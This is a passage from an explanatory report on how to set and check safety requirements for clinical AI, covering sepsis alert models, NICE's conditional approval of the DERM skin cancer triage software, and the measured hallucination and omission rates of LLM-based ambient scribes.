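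Those figures can't be fairly compared with Epic's 33% and 12%, which look far worse. The 38% depends on the judgement of clinicians who had just read an alert that the patient might have sepsis, whereas the Michigan team applied fixed criteria to the records.

The developers' 2022 outcome study compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert was not confirmed in that time. The first group had lower mortality, among other benefits, and Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Study Shows Johns Hopkins AI System Catches Sepsis Sooner* (2022) quotes the lead researcher as "seeing lives saved". Mirugwe calls the study a trial, but it did not randomise patients. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, and the groups differed in how fast someone responded.

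A fast response to an alert may be a sign of good care in general. A nurse with four patients will confirm an alert sooner than a nurse with nine, and will also notice sooner that a drip has stopped. As an invented example, suppose the alert has no effect and 1,000 patients with sepsis are split evenly between quiet and busy shifts. On quiet shifts, 10% of patients die and staff confirm 80% of alerts promptly. On busy shifts, 16% die and staff confirm 40% promptly.

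| | Prompt confirmation | Late or no confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet shifts | 400 patients, 40 deaths | 100 patients, 10 deaths |
| Busy shifts | 200 patients, 32 deaths | 300 patients, 48 deaths |
| Total | 600 patients, 72 deaths (12.0%) | 400 patients, 58 deaths (14.5%) |

Patients whose alerts are confirmed promptly die 17% less often, although the alert did not help them. Statisticians can adjust for how ill the patients were, but hospital records rarely show how busy or attentive the staff were. Clear-cut cases cause a similar problem, because a doctor can confirm them quickly and would have treated them quickly without the alert.

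TREWS may still save lives. The study is good evidence that some part of the combination of alert and prompt response is associated with survival, and most sepsis software has less evidence behind it. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only 3 of the 11 studies it reviewed had measured what happened to care or to patients. One was a trial in Thailand that randomised clusters of patients. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour of arrival, about 8 percentage points more than without it. That design separates the alert's effect from the staff's attentiveness, but only for the timing of treatment, not for survival.

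*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found 19% lower mortality where hospitals had introduced an alert system (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). This is some evidence that alerts are useful, but it does not separate the effect of the software from the effects of the training and new treatment routine that came with it.

### How a score becomes a benefit or a harm

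An alert can help a patient only if the score crosses the threshold before clinicians have acted, somebody sees the alert in time and believes it, and the hospital can then provide the treatment. If any step fails, the patient is no better off than without the software. Patients can also end up worse off, because each alert takes staff time from other patients and the absence of an alert may reassure staff who ought to be worried.

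The Michigan results can show how much the later steps matter. For every 1,000 stays, the first version of the model flagged about 181. Of these, 22 involved sepsis, and in about 5 of those 22 the patient had not received antibiotics promptly. Another 44 stays involved sepsis but had no alert.

Two hypothetical wards each have 1,000 such stays, and the model has the same sensitivity, specificity and AUC on both. On the first ward, a dedicated team checks every alert within the hour, so up to 5 patients get treatment sooner. On the second, staff can check only a third of the alerts in time and cannot tell which ones to choose, so they reach one or two of the 5. If they have also come to treat the absence of an alert as a good sign, and this delays treatment for 2 of the 44 patients without an alert, the second ward is slightly worse off than before it bought the software.

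The response rates here are invented, but the mechanism is plausible. Mirugwe reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The model's performance can also depend on which patients a hospital treats. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study in which the first version of the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

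### Safety as a property of the whole

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in complex systems, generalized this kind of reasoning. In her approach, known as system safety, engineers begin with the losses they want to prevent and work back to the hazards that could cause them. They then look for whatever allows those hazards to arise, including management and working practices. Kroll and colleagues, who build on her work, call safety an emergent property, meaning that it is simple to describe at the level of the whole system but awkward or impossible to describe at the level of the parts. Examining the model, the nurses or the mute button separately would not reveal the second ward's problem.

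One of Leveson's cases was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that killed or injured several patients in the 1980s. Kroll and colleagues cite it to show how confidence in a design can lead operators and regulators to discount reports of harm. Their account of AI draws on a list of organisational faults that investigators keep finding after disasters, such as constant rush and a reluctance to pass on bad news. The fault most relevant to sepsis alerts is the habit of leaving a difficult decision to the last person in the chain. If a tool raises 24 false alerts for each true one and a nurse dismisses the true one, an inquiry may well blame the nurse. Kroll and colleagues use the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person in that position, who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

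They also doubt that a human backup works well, because people who are not actively in control tend to lose track of the situation. They warn against treating a "safety culture" as something a hospital can install. Allowing nurses to raise concerns changes little unless the hospital has decided in advance that such a concern will stop the process.

McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, reach a similar position from medicine, by comparing software with drugs. A drug's molecule does not cure anyone by itself. Whether it heals, poisons or does nothing depends on the dose, the timing and the choice of patient, and clinical research tests the drug together with those instructions. The researchers call this combination an intervention ensemble. For clinical AI it has six elements:

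1. The use case, which explains how the tool is supposed to benefit patients or the health system.
2. The task and outcome, including how staff will use the result.
3. Performance thresholds, judged against the relevant alternatives.
4. Performance in different groups of patients.
5. The conditions under which the tool works, and its limits.
6. A plan for monitoring it in use.

On this view, an Epic alert sent to a rapid response team at a threshold of 6 and one sent to a ward doctor at a threshold of 9 are separate interventions, like two doses of a drug, and each needs its own evidence. McCradden and colleagues also cite Elish's study of another alert system, Sepsis Watch, whose effectiveness depended heavily on nurses who contacted the treating teams and persuaded them to act. A hospital that bought the model but did not employ nurses to do this would be using an untested intervention.

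In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) at the University of York try to turn the whole-system view into a reviewable document. Some of them also worked on AMLAS and the sepsis treatment study. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The safety case has an ethical argument about trade-offs with values such as privacy and fairness, a system argument about hazards and their controls, and an argument about the model itself, made using AMLAS. They add a further argument if the product relies on a general-purpose model. The arguments are linked, so when one changes, reviewers can see which claims in the others to recheck. For instance, if a hospital began muting its sepsis alerts for eight hours, the system argument could no longer rely on the sensitivity that the model argument had established without muting.

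### The case for limits on the model

The Epic case is the strongest evidence against putting the whole system first. Measuring the model revealed the first version's weakness. The Michigan team needed records and a definition of sepsis, but did not need to observe wards. With 2,552 cases, they could place the AUC between 0.62 and 0.64. Other researchers repeated the exercise elsewhere, Epic rebuilt the model, and Wong, Currey and colleagues showed that the new version was better by running both on the same patients. A hospital can use results like these to choose between products, and a regulator can refuse to approve a product that falls short.

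A claim about the whole system is much harder to prove wrong. Suppose that 14% of patients with sepsis die, the average in the emergency department studies, and that a new alert system would cut this by a tenth, to 12.6%. A randomised trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 9,200 patients with sepsis in each group. At the rate of sepsis in the four American health systems, that means about 560,000 admissions, and more if the trial randomised whole wards. Few hospitals could run such a trial, and none could repeat it after each software update. Meanwhile, a supplier can say that its system works when staff use it properly, and blame any bad result on staff using it improperly.

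A narrow claim is also easier to support. A software specialist at a medical-device regulator told McGarry and colleagues that a company claiming to monitor every aspect of diabetes would need 20 years to gather enough evidence. The same must be true of a claim that an entire sepsis service is safe.

Critics can make the same complaint about safety cases. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is no robust evidence that safety cases work as a method of regulation, and that organisations adopt them largely because they seem sensible. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, a review highlighted how a safety case can become a paper exercise. Habli and colleagues cite Leveson among the critics of safety cases, so people who agree that safety is a property of the whole system still disagree about how to demonstrate it.

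Responsibility is easier to assign when a requirement applies to the model alone. If a model must find 80% of cases and finds 60%, everybody knows who has to fix it. When safety depends on the supplier, the hospital, the laboratory and the night shift together, each can blame the others. Epic is right that each organisation chooses its own threshold, but by saying so it also shifts part of the blame to the customer. Kroll and colleagues see the same danger, which they call the problem of many hands, but they blame it on systems that nobody has analysed as a whole. They propose traceability, a record that connects each requirement to the person who must meet it. That would help, provided someone has the power to enforce it. How the law divides responsibility is a separate matter, which the British rules illustrate.

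The case for model limits also has a weakness, because its best example depends on a choice that has little to do with the model. The Epic model's AUC was 0.76 or 0.63, depending on who defined sepsis and when they stopped counting the model's predictions. The Michigan team found the more useful answer because they measured the model by asking what a clinician on the ward would already have known.

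### Limiting losses or designing them out

People who favour limits on the model often also treat safety as a probability to reduce below an agreed figure, while Leveson's followers would rather remove the hazard. This disagreement is separate from the question of whether to set limits for the model or the whole service, since a hospital could set a probability limit for its whole service, such as a maximum share of patients with sepsis who wait more than three hours for antibiotics.

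Kroll and colleagues object that organisations often multiply together several small failure probabilities, some merely asserted by a manufacturer, and then ignore the risk because the result is tiny. This calculation underestimates the risk if errors coincide, as they did for the model and its reviewers in the earlier example of a diagnostic service. Suppose that doctors miss 20% of sepsis cases early on and the model misses 40%. If the errors were independent, both would miss only 8% of cases. But a model that has learned to predict which patients doctors suspect will tend to miss the patients whom doctors miss. In the extreme case, the model flags only patients whom doctors already suspect, so both miss 20% of cases and the software catches none that doctors would have missed.

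A designer can remove a hazard without knowing how often it would occur. An eight-hour mute is dangerous because a patient's score can rise without staff being alerted. The hospital could cancel the mute whenever the score rises by a set amount. It could also have nurses screen every patient at fixed times, whatever the score, so that no one's care depends on an alert. Kroll and colleagues find the same idea in early writing on factory safety, including a 1915 text recommending machines that force workers to take any essential precaution before continuing the job.

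Medicine offers fewer chances to do this than a factory, because the main hazard is unrecognised sepsis, which existed before the software and which no design will abolish. Each remedy also has drawbacks that somebody has to measure. Cancelling mutes produces more alerts, and fixed screening takes nurses' time. Treating everyone with a fever would nearly eliminate late antibiotics, but many people would get drugs they don't need. At some point the hospital has to weigh the rate of missed cases against the rate of false alarms and decide how much of each it will accept.

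It therefore seems sensible to design out the hazards that the software introduces and set numerical limits on the ones it was bought to reduce. However, a hospital has to notice a hazard before it can do either. For example, nobody would have set a limit on the harm from muting before someone thought to simulate it.

### What each side can concede

Those who want limits on the model can accept that a threshold must be set for each deployment. In the four American health systems, the score threshold that found 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37, so a limit that fixed the score would have been meaningless. A useful limit would specify the definition of sepsis, exclude scores produced after clinicians had acted, count patients without a usable score, and apply with the hospital's actual mute settings switched on. All of this can still be measured, but the manufacturer can't measure it once for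 every hospital.

Those who put the system first already accept that the model matters. Kroll and colleagues call component tests necessary, McCradden and colleagues include performance thresholds in their ensemble, and a BIG safety case contains an argument about the model. It is harder for them to state in advance what result would show that their arrangement is unsafe. Without such a statement, people could defend a whole-system safety case after almost any outcome.

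For sepsis, a hospital could measure some of those results without a trial of half a million people. It could require clinicians to evaluate 90% of alerts within an hour. The TREWS hospitals, at 53%, would have failed that standard. Staff could meet such a target by dismissing alerts without reading them, so the hospital would also have to count the patients with sepsis who waited too long for antibiotics, including those for whom no alert appeared.

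## Skin cancer triage: removing the human reader in stages

DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by Skin Analytics, assesses photographs of moles and other skin lesions. It can discharge people from England's urgent skin cancer pathway without a dermatologist looking at their case. A patient whose cancer it misses may go home, whereas a patient whose sepsis alert never comes is still in a hospital, where a nurse may notice that something is wrong.

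The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which technologies to use, explains the appeal of automating triage in its *Committee discussion*. UK dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year, about 60% of them urgent, and only 6% of the urgent ones turn out to be cancer. In 2021 at least ten English trusts had no consultant dermatologist.

Most hospitals have started with a second read, in which a clinician reviews the case after the AI has assessed it. They plan to drop that review once they are confident in the AI. Whether that is safe depends largely on what the second reader contributes and on how anyone would notice missed cancers afterwards.

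### From referral to discharge

In *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (2023), Thomas, Hyde and colleagues describe the route at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk, where DERM assessed about 11,000 patients. Some of the researchers work for Skin Analytics.

1. A GP refers the patient, who attends a photography hub.
2. A clinical photographer or healthcare assistant takes a medical history and checks that DERM may assess the lesion. They photograph it with a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens, a magnifier for examining skin.
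3. DERM labels the lesion as one of three cancers, one of three conditions that are precancerous or need checking, or benign. If a lesion could be several things, DERM gives the most serious label whose threshold it crosses, even if another is more likely.
4. If every lesion is benign, the patient is eligible for discharge. Otherwise a hospital dermatologist reviews the images and decides what to do.
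5. At these two hospitals, a consultant dermatologist working with Skin Analytics checked each proposed discharge within 48 hours and could overturn it.

In autonomous use, the fifth step disappears. The patient receives the result, with advice to seek help if the lesion changes.

DERM may not assess lesions that are wider than 15 millimetres, ulcerated, already biopsied or hidden by hair, tattoos or scars. It also may not assess lesions under a nail, on the genitals or on the palms and soles. About a quarter of the lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible, and a dermatologist assesses them instead. DERM's published sensitivity therefore applies only to the remaining three-quarters. It also depends on the person taking the smartphone picture recognising ineligible lesions, because without a second read nobody else sees the picture before the patient is discharged.

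### The company's targets

Thomas and colleagues report that the company set DERM's thresholds to reach a sensitivity of at least 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, and 90% for basal cell carcinoma. Melanoma accounts for about 1% of skin cancers and 90% of deaths from them. The lower target for basal cell carcinoma fits English referral guidance, under which GPs normally make routine referrals for suspected cases.

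Skin Analytics says it based the targets on the highest clinical performance in published studies, and that its advisory committee of dermatologists and health economists agreed on them. It doesn't name the studies or explain how many missed melanomas would be too many. The company gives more justification than there was for the 85% figure in eye screening, but it again relies on a comparison with what clinicians achieve and doesn't estimate the harm from a miss.

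The company's latest figures cover December 2023 to November 2025:

| | Target sensitivity | Reported sensitivity | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 95% | 97% | 1,889 |
| Invasive melanoma | 95% | 98% | 1,041 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 95% | 98% | 2,334 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 90% | 98% | 5,420 |
| All skin cancers | None given | 98% | 9,742 |

With this many cases, chance is a minor concern. The 95% confidence interval for melanoma sensitivity is roughly 96% to 98%, entirely above the 95% target. That target would have allowed about 94 missed melanomas, and the reported result implies about 57. The larger uncertainty is whether the company knows about all the missed cases.

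### NICE's reading of the evidence

NICE examined earlier company data on 85,955 lesions from April 2020 to November 2023. The reported sensitivity was 97% for cancer and 95% for melanoma. But only 27,747 of those lesions, just under a third, came from hospital services using a recent version of DERM and had a final outcome that could be used to calculate sensitivity.

Two studies compared DERM directly with dermatologists. In DERM-003 the dermatologists saw patients in person, and in DERM-005 they worked from images. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

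| | DERM | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| DERM-003: sensitivity for cancer | 96.0% (92.6 to 98.0) | 93.8% (90.0 to 96.3) |
| DERM-003: specificity | 45.0% (39.5 to 50.6) | 77.4% (72.4 to 81.8) |
| DERM-005: sensitivity for cancer | 94.0% (84.7 to 98.1) | 97.0% (88.7 to 99.5) |
| DERM-005: specificity | 73.3% (69.9 to 76.4) | 71.9% (68.4 to 75.1) |

In DERM-003, the software was about as sensitive as the dermatologists, but it flagged more than twice the share of harmless lesions as they did. A single dermatologist supplied the reference diagnosis for lesions that were not biopsied, which NICE's committee considered a possible source of bias.

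DERM-005 is closer to how the NHS uses the software, but it is small. Its percentages are consistent with 67 cancers, of which DERM missed four and the dermatologists missed two. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, DERM's sensitivity could be anywhere from roughly 10 percentage points worse than the dermatologists' to 4 points better.

Neither study tested for equivalence, and neither result rules out a meaningful shortfall in the way that a non-inferiority trial with a fixed margin would. The committee noted that the confidence intervals overlapped and concluded that there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive. That conclusion is accurate but weak, because small studies produce wide intervals, which tend to overlap. The same document later gives a firmer conclusion, that the evidence suggested DERM "would not miss more cancers" than a dermatologist, but the two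 studies don't establish this.

### Why a high NPV proves little

Supporters of autonomous use often cite DERM's negative predictive value (NPV), which Skin Analytics reports as 99.9% for melanoma.

As with the target for colon capsules, a test that clears everyone can have a high NPV. If 2% of 100,000 lesions are cancers, clearing them all gives an NPV of 98%. A test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 45%, the figure from DERM-003, would clear 44,100 harmless lesions and 200 cancers. Its NPV would be about 99.5%, even though it missed one cancer in ten, twice as many as DERM's melanoma target allows.

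This matters because NPV has been proposed as the national standard. In NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), the consultancy Edge Health recommends that software for this job have an NPV of at least 99% for melanoma. It derived that figure by pooling two studies of dermatologists, covering 1,714 lesions in total, in which the NPV was 98.9%.

Edge Health then analysed 33,693 lesions that DERM had assessed at ten hospital services, including 835 melanomas. DERM labelled 776 of the melanomas correctly and 59 as something else, giving a sensitivity of 92.9% and an NPV of 99.8%. With the same number of correct negatives, DERM could have missed 271 melanomas, nearly a third, and still met the 99% standard for NPV.

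NPV is useful to someone who has just received a benign result because it measures how likely that result is to be correct, which sensitivity does not. Edge Health also understood the problem with prevalence. It chose the two studies because melanoma was about as common in them (2.7%) as among DERM's patients (2.5%), and it calls the 99% a starting point for evaluation. The comparison with dermatologists is reasonable, but a 99% minimum for new products would exclude very few of them.

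In the same analysis, 19 of the 59 melanomas with another label had a label that sent them to a dermatologist anyway. The other 40, which included one nodular melanoma and 17 early melanomas that were still in situ, did not. DERM's sensitivity for melanoma was therefore 95.2% when counted by whether the patient would be referred, which is what matters for discharge. That is just above the company's target.

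Dermatologists make mistakes too. Edge Health lists 106 lesions that DERM marked as melanoma but hospital dermatologists judged benign from the images. All 106 patients eventually had a biopsy, and Edge Health suggests that many may have had it sooner because of DERM's label.

### What the second read buys

NICE's external assessors estimated that if DERM alone has a sensitivity of 95%, a second read raises it to about 98%. They took this from an Edge Health evaluation of one NHS service. Out of 1,000 cancers, DERM would miss 50 and the reviewers would find about 30 of those.

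Thomas and colleagues counted what the second readers did at Birmingham and West Suffolk, where the company replaced version A of DERM with version B in April 2022.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients DERM proposed to discharge | 1,561 | 1,783 |
| Discharges that the second reader overturned | 583 | 734 |
| Cancers found among those overturned | 12 | 0 |

The readers overturned between 36% and 49% of discharges, depending on the hospital and the version, so they clearly did not defer to the software, as people often worry reviewers will. But their caution created a lot of work. With version A, they read 130 cases for each cancer they found and sent 49 patients to a hospital dermatologist. With version B, they sent 734 patients and found no cancers.

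Thomas and colleagues concluded that the evidence was sufficient to remove the second read for low-risk lesions. Version B had referred all 76 melanomas at the two hospitals. That is enough to show with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is above 95%, but by the calculation used for eye screening, the sample would have been too small to show this if Version B had missed even one melanoma.

The clean record did not last. Edge Health's data cover ten services instead of two, from the month version B came into use to January 2024, and include the 40 melanomas that DERM did not flag. Clinicians were still reading the proposed discharges then. In an autonomous service, most of those 40 people would probably have been discharged, unless they had another suspicious lesion.

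Skin Analytics calculates in *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* that a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals would save about £60,000 and 900 dermatologist appointments by dropping the second read. About 7,500 of those referrals would be eligible for DERM. If 6% of them have cancer, DERM would miss 22 or 23 of the 450 cancers, and second readers would find 13 or 14 of those missed. The second read would therefore use about £4,400 and 67 appointments for each additional cancer found.

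Whether that is too much depends on which cancers they are and what else the dermatologists would be doing. More than half of the cancers in the company's figures are basal cell carcinomas, where a delay usually matters less. For a melanoma, £4,400 seems cheap. The use of appointments is a more serious concern than the money, because the people waiting for them may have cancer too. Skin Analytics told NICE that a third of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas are on non-urgent pathways, where patients may wait up to a year. If those patients got the 67 appointments, dermatologists might find more than one dangerous cancer, but nobody has shown that the appointments would go to them.

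### How anyone finds the misses

As in breast screening, patients with a negative result do not normally have a biopsy, and performing one on everybody would be unethical. Thomas and colleagues required a laboratory report to confirm each cancer, but accepted a dermatologist's opinion that a lesion was harmless. A melanoma that DERM and the dermatologist both classified as benign therefore counted as a success for the software.

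Removing the second reader makes this worse. Take the 1,000 cancers again, with 50 that DERM misses, and suppose that one in five of the people who go home with cancer later comes back to the same service. (The one in five is invented.)

| | With a second read | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers DERM flags | 950 | 950 |
| Misses the second reader finds | 30 | 0 |
| People sent home with cancer | 20 | 50 |
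| Of those, people who come back | 4 | 10 |
| Sensitivity as measured | 950 of 984 (96.5%) | 950 of 960 (99.0%) |

DERM's true sensitivity is 95% in both columns, but dropping the second read sends 30 more people home with cancer and raises the measured sensitivity. A hospital that has stopped second reads should therefore not be reassured by a rising sensitivity. The company's 98% may still be right, and many of the patients behind it probably did have a second read.

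Autonomous services depend heavily on patients coming back. Thomas and colleagues found no patients who had returned with cancer in the same lesion after the pathway discharged them following a DERM assessment, and they put the service's sensitivity at "100% to date". They counted a return as a miss only if it happened within six months. Edge Health found 24 lesions that patients brought back after an AI assessment and a dermatologist's discharge, including one melanoma and four squamous cell carcinomas. The average gap was 16 months. A six-month limit would miss many such returns, but a longer gap makes it harder to know whether the cancer was there the first time. Seven of the 24 lesions had a biopsy on both visits, and some had changed from benign to suspicious in between.

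Patients may also return through a different route. In 2018, 37% of skin cancers were diagnosed outside the urgent pathway, so a hospital that searches only its own urgent referrals will miss some. A national cancer registry would cover these cases. One hospital service told Edge Health it would text patients six months after discharge to ask whether they still had concerns, and another has its dermatologists review the images of all benign lesions. Edge Health proposes a regular audit in which clinicians treat a sample of proposed discharges as if they were high-risk. If 0.2% of negative results are wrong, the audit would need about 4,000 negative results to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate had doubled.

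When the company learns of a missed cancer, it first checks the laboratory report to see how certain the diagnosis was and how far the cancer had developed. Three dermatologists and an AI expert then review the photographs and the patient's history. They decide whether the lesion should have been excluded, there was a technical fault, the cancer looked unusual, or the AI simply made an error. If the patient had come back with the same lesion, they also judge whether the cancer was probably present at the first visit. Thomas and colleagues recommend collecting the findings in a register, with thresholds that trigger a deeper investigation.

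This process is sensible, but lesions that should have been excluded need monitoring. Version A labelled two deposits of melanoma beneath the skin as benign, and the panel decided that they had been unsuitable for the service because nothing was visible on the surface. That may be a fair judgement of the software, but for the patient the service still missed a melanoma, and a hospital that counts only the AI's errors would overlook such cases.

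### From "more research" to conditional use

NICE's committee first proposed to recommend DERM only for research, and its draft asked for studies comparing the software with and without a professional's review. NICE's *Diagnostics Consultation Document* records the objections that followed. NHS England argued that only automated use could really reduce the burden of first assessments, because remote image review still takes up dermatologists' time. Skin Analytics pointed out that the shortage of dermatologists could not be fixed soon, since specialist training takes at least seven years.

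A resolution panel, which considers complaints that NICE has broken its own procedures, decided that the committee had not followed the framework for early assessments. Under that framework, set out in NICE's *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions* (2024), a technology can qualify for conditional use if it has some acceptance among patients and staff, acceptable risks and acceptable evidence of potential benefit. The panel decided that DERM would have qualified if the committee had followed the framework. The recommendation therefore changed because the committee should have applied a different standard of proof, although no one had produced the missing comparison.

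NICE's final guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (HTE24), published on 1 May 2025, allows the NHS to use DERM for three years while the company collects more evidence. People with black or brown skin must have a professional review, and someone must regularly monitor the software's performance. For everyone else, a professional review is one of several extra protections to use "when necessary". None of these conditions is numerical, and NICE did not adopt the company's 95%, Edge Health's 99% or any other minimum below which a hospital would have to stop using DERM.

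NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* says a hospital should consider starting with a second read and can move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". Patients must give informed consent before DERM analyses their images.

NHS England doesn't define "local confidence". Thomas and colleagues had suggested a firmer requirement, that the software meet its target sensitivity for at least six months at two sites. Skin Analytics reads the NHS wording as a test of whether staff take good photographs and apply the exclusions properly, and says DERM's own performance is not in question.

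That reading has some practical support. In three months, a trust with 10,000 referrals a year would see about 110 cancers that DERM could assess. DERM would miss five or six, and the second readers would find perhaps three of those, which is far too few to tell a sensitivity of 95% from one of 90%. A trial period can reveal bad photographs much sooner. At the first two hospitals, for example, an audit found that staff had taken some pictures with an unapproved lens. But a hospital that can't check the sensitivity itself relies on national data, which get weaker as more hospitals drop the second read.

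### Black and brown skin

The evidence is most limited for people with dark skin. NICE reports that nobody in DERM-003 and 1% of people in DERM-005 had black skin. At Birmingham and West Suffolk, 94 lesions in people with the two darkest skin types had a final diagnosis, and one met the study's definition of skin cancer. DERM referred it, which gives a sensitivity of 100% with a confidence interval that starts at 2.5%.

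The company's more recent data show no missed cancers in this group, but NICE's committee thought the numbers were still too small. They will grow slowly because, according to figures NICE received, fewer than 0.5% of skin cancers in the UK occur in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups. At the rate the company has been recording cancers, it would record about 14,600 in three years, at most 73 of them in these groups. If DERM missed none of those, that would be just enough to show a sensitivity above 95% for cancer overall, but not for melanoma.

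The exclusions also affect these patients more. DERM cannot assess lesions on the palms and soles, which are more common among them and carry a higher risk of cancer. This may protect them from the software's mistakes, but they also benefit less from any time it saves. For those whom DERM does assess, the second read adds little work. Skin Analytics estimates that it sends 2% to 4% of patients to a clinician for this reason.

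### Objections from patients and dermatologists

The lay members of NICE's committee preferred a face-to-face assessment and were particularly uneasy about using AI without a professional's review. Early in the process, they had asked what would ensure that an experienced dermatologist always looked at the images. When DERM is used autonomously, nothing ensures this for the patients it discharges. The lay members also expected that some people would not believe a benign result from a machine and would return to their GP, using up some of the time saved.

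Interviews with 21 people who had been offered DERM were more favourable. The interviewees were very satisfied, mostly because of the speed, although some found the AI acceptable partly because of a professional's review. The interviews could not include the views of anyone who later learned that the service had missed their cancer.

The British Association of Dermatologists has been critical for several years. Skin Analytics' *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022) describes the company as "extremely disappointed" by the association's public letter and lists the company's attempts to contact the association. In its submission to NICE, the association said the software's place in the pathway was not clearly defined, and asked for studies in more varied populations. It also asked where the company would set the thresholds once the second read was gone. High sensitivity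 without high specificity would send more people to hospital and increase the workload.

One of the association's complaints, that DERM adds steps but no value unless it makes the diagnosis directly, supports autonomy. The second-read figures partly support this complaint, since a dermatologist still reads every case and returns two in five to the hospital. Keeping the reader for safety removes much of the reason for buying the software.

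NICE's clinical experts were worried about people who do not have cancer but need treatment. DERM recognises only a few kinds of benign lesion and cannot diagnose inflammatory conditions. A dermatologist might have diagnosed and treated the problem at the first appointment, whereas a patient whom DERM discharges may have to join the routine queue. Sensitivity does not measure the harm that a correct negative result can cause in this way.

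### The 2026 revision

In March 2026 NICE changed the evidence it requires from the company. NICE's original *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* listed a comparison of accuracy between DERM and ordinary remote dermatology as essential, and NICE said the comparison could help show whether autonomous use was reliable and safe. In the revised plan, NICE lists the comparison only as evidence that supports a decision, and describes the existing evidence as good but indirect. Evidence on workload and on accuracy in black and brown skin remains essential. NICE's recommendations have not changed, although the guidance has a new number, HTG746.

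The committee could therefore approve DERM for routine use without seeing the head-to-head comparison its members had asked for. The missing comparison may matter less because the company's own data now include almost 10,000 cancers, a number that a new study would be unlikely to match. The additional cases make the estimate more precise, but the data still leave out any cancers that nobody looked for.

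NICE also improved the plan in one respect when it revised it, by requesting data both from hospitals that use DERM autonomously and from those that keep a professional review. These data could show how many cancers the reviewers find in patients whom the software alone would have sent home. NICE also suggests that the company track how often clinicians disagree with DERM. At hospitals that use DERM autonomously, clinicians can disagree about the patients it refers, but they routinely see its proposed discharges only for people with black or brown skin.

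## AI-written clinical notes: human checking as the safety control

Hospitals that use DERM hope to drop the second read. When software writes clinical notes, a person still checks every patient's note, and the software's makers rely on that check to catch its errors.

An ambient scribe converts the speech in a consultation to text and drafts a note for the patient's record using a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text. Clinicians use TORTUS, a scribe made by the British company TORTUS AI, in general practice, hospitals and emergency care. A clinician must review each draft before it enters the record. Other clinicians who did not hear the conversation may later rely on the note to prescribe drugs or order tests.

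### Why one error rate is not enough

Errors are harder to count in a clinical note than in a cancer test. The test gives one answer per patient, so a tester can count how many people with cancer it misses, but a note contains dozens of statements, and two good doctors would choose different ones. An AI-written note can include something nobody said (a hallucination), leave out something important, or distort what the patient said. Khalil, in *Hardening The Shell*, describes a patient who takes paracetamol "when needed" but whose note records 500 mg twice a day.

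A limit on only one kind of error is easy to meet. A one-sentence note contains no hallucinations if the sentence is true, and a full transcript omits nothing but takes too long to read.

Errors also vary enormously in importance. Suppose that two scribes each make 3,000 errors in 10,000 notes. (All the figures in this example are invented, including the weights.)

| Type of error | Weight | Scribe A | Scribe B |
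|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial, such as the wrong year for an old sprain | 1 | 2,950 | 2,600 |
| Moderate, such as a missing symptom that delays a test | 20 | 45 | 300 |
| Serious, such as a missing drug allergy | 1,000 | 5 | 100 |
| Total errors | | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Weighted harm | | 8,850 | 108,600 |

The error rates are identical, but B causes about 12 times as much harm. People will disagree about the weights, but B is worse under any weights that rise with severity.

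Even with a limit on the weighted total, these weights would let a company offset one extra missing allergy by correcting 1,000 trivial slips. A requirement should therefore include a separate cap on serious errors. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 note in 1,000 contains a serious error, a tester would need to check about 3,000 notes and find no serious errors.

### Counting hallucinations and omissions

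In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues report a manual check of LLM-written notes that they believe was the largest at the time. They all worked for TORTUS AI.

The researchers ran 18 experiments, varying the model's instructions or the steps it followed. Each experiment used 25 transcripts of mock GP consultations, producing 450 notes in total. Two doctors from a pool of 50 checked each note, comparing every sentence with the transcript and looking for relevant parts that the note left out. A senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

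| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of the errors) | 286 (17% of the errors) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one in Asgari and colleagues' study. The researchers emphasise that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but omissions were much more common. The headline percentages obscure this because the 3.45% omission rate is a share of everything people said in the consultation, including small talk.

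The 1.47% is an average over all the experiments, including some that worked badly. One version, in which the model first broke the transcript into separate facts, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Over 25 notes, one of the two best versions made 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions, while the other made 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. A limit on major hallucinations alone would have favoured the first of these, despite its 10 major omissions.

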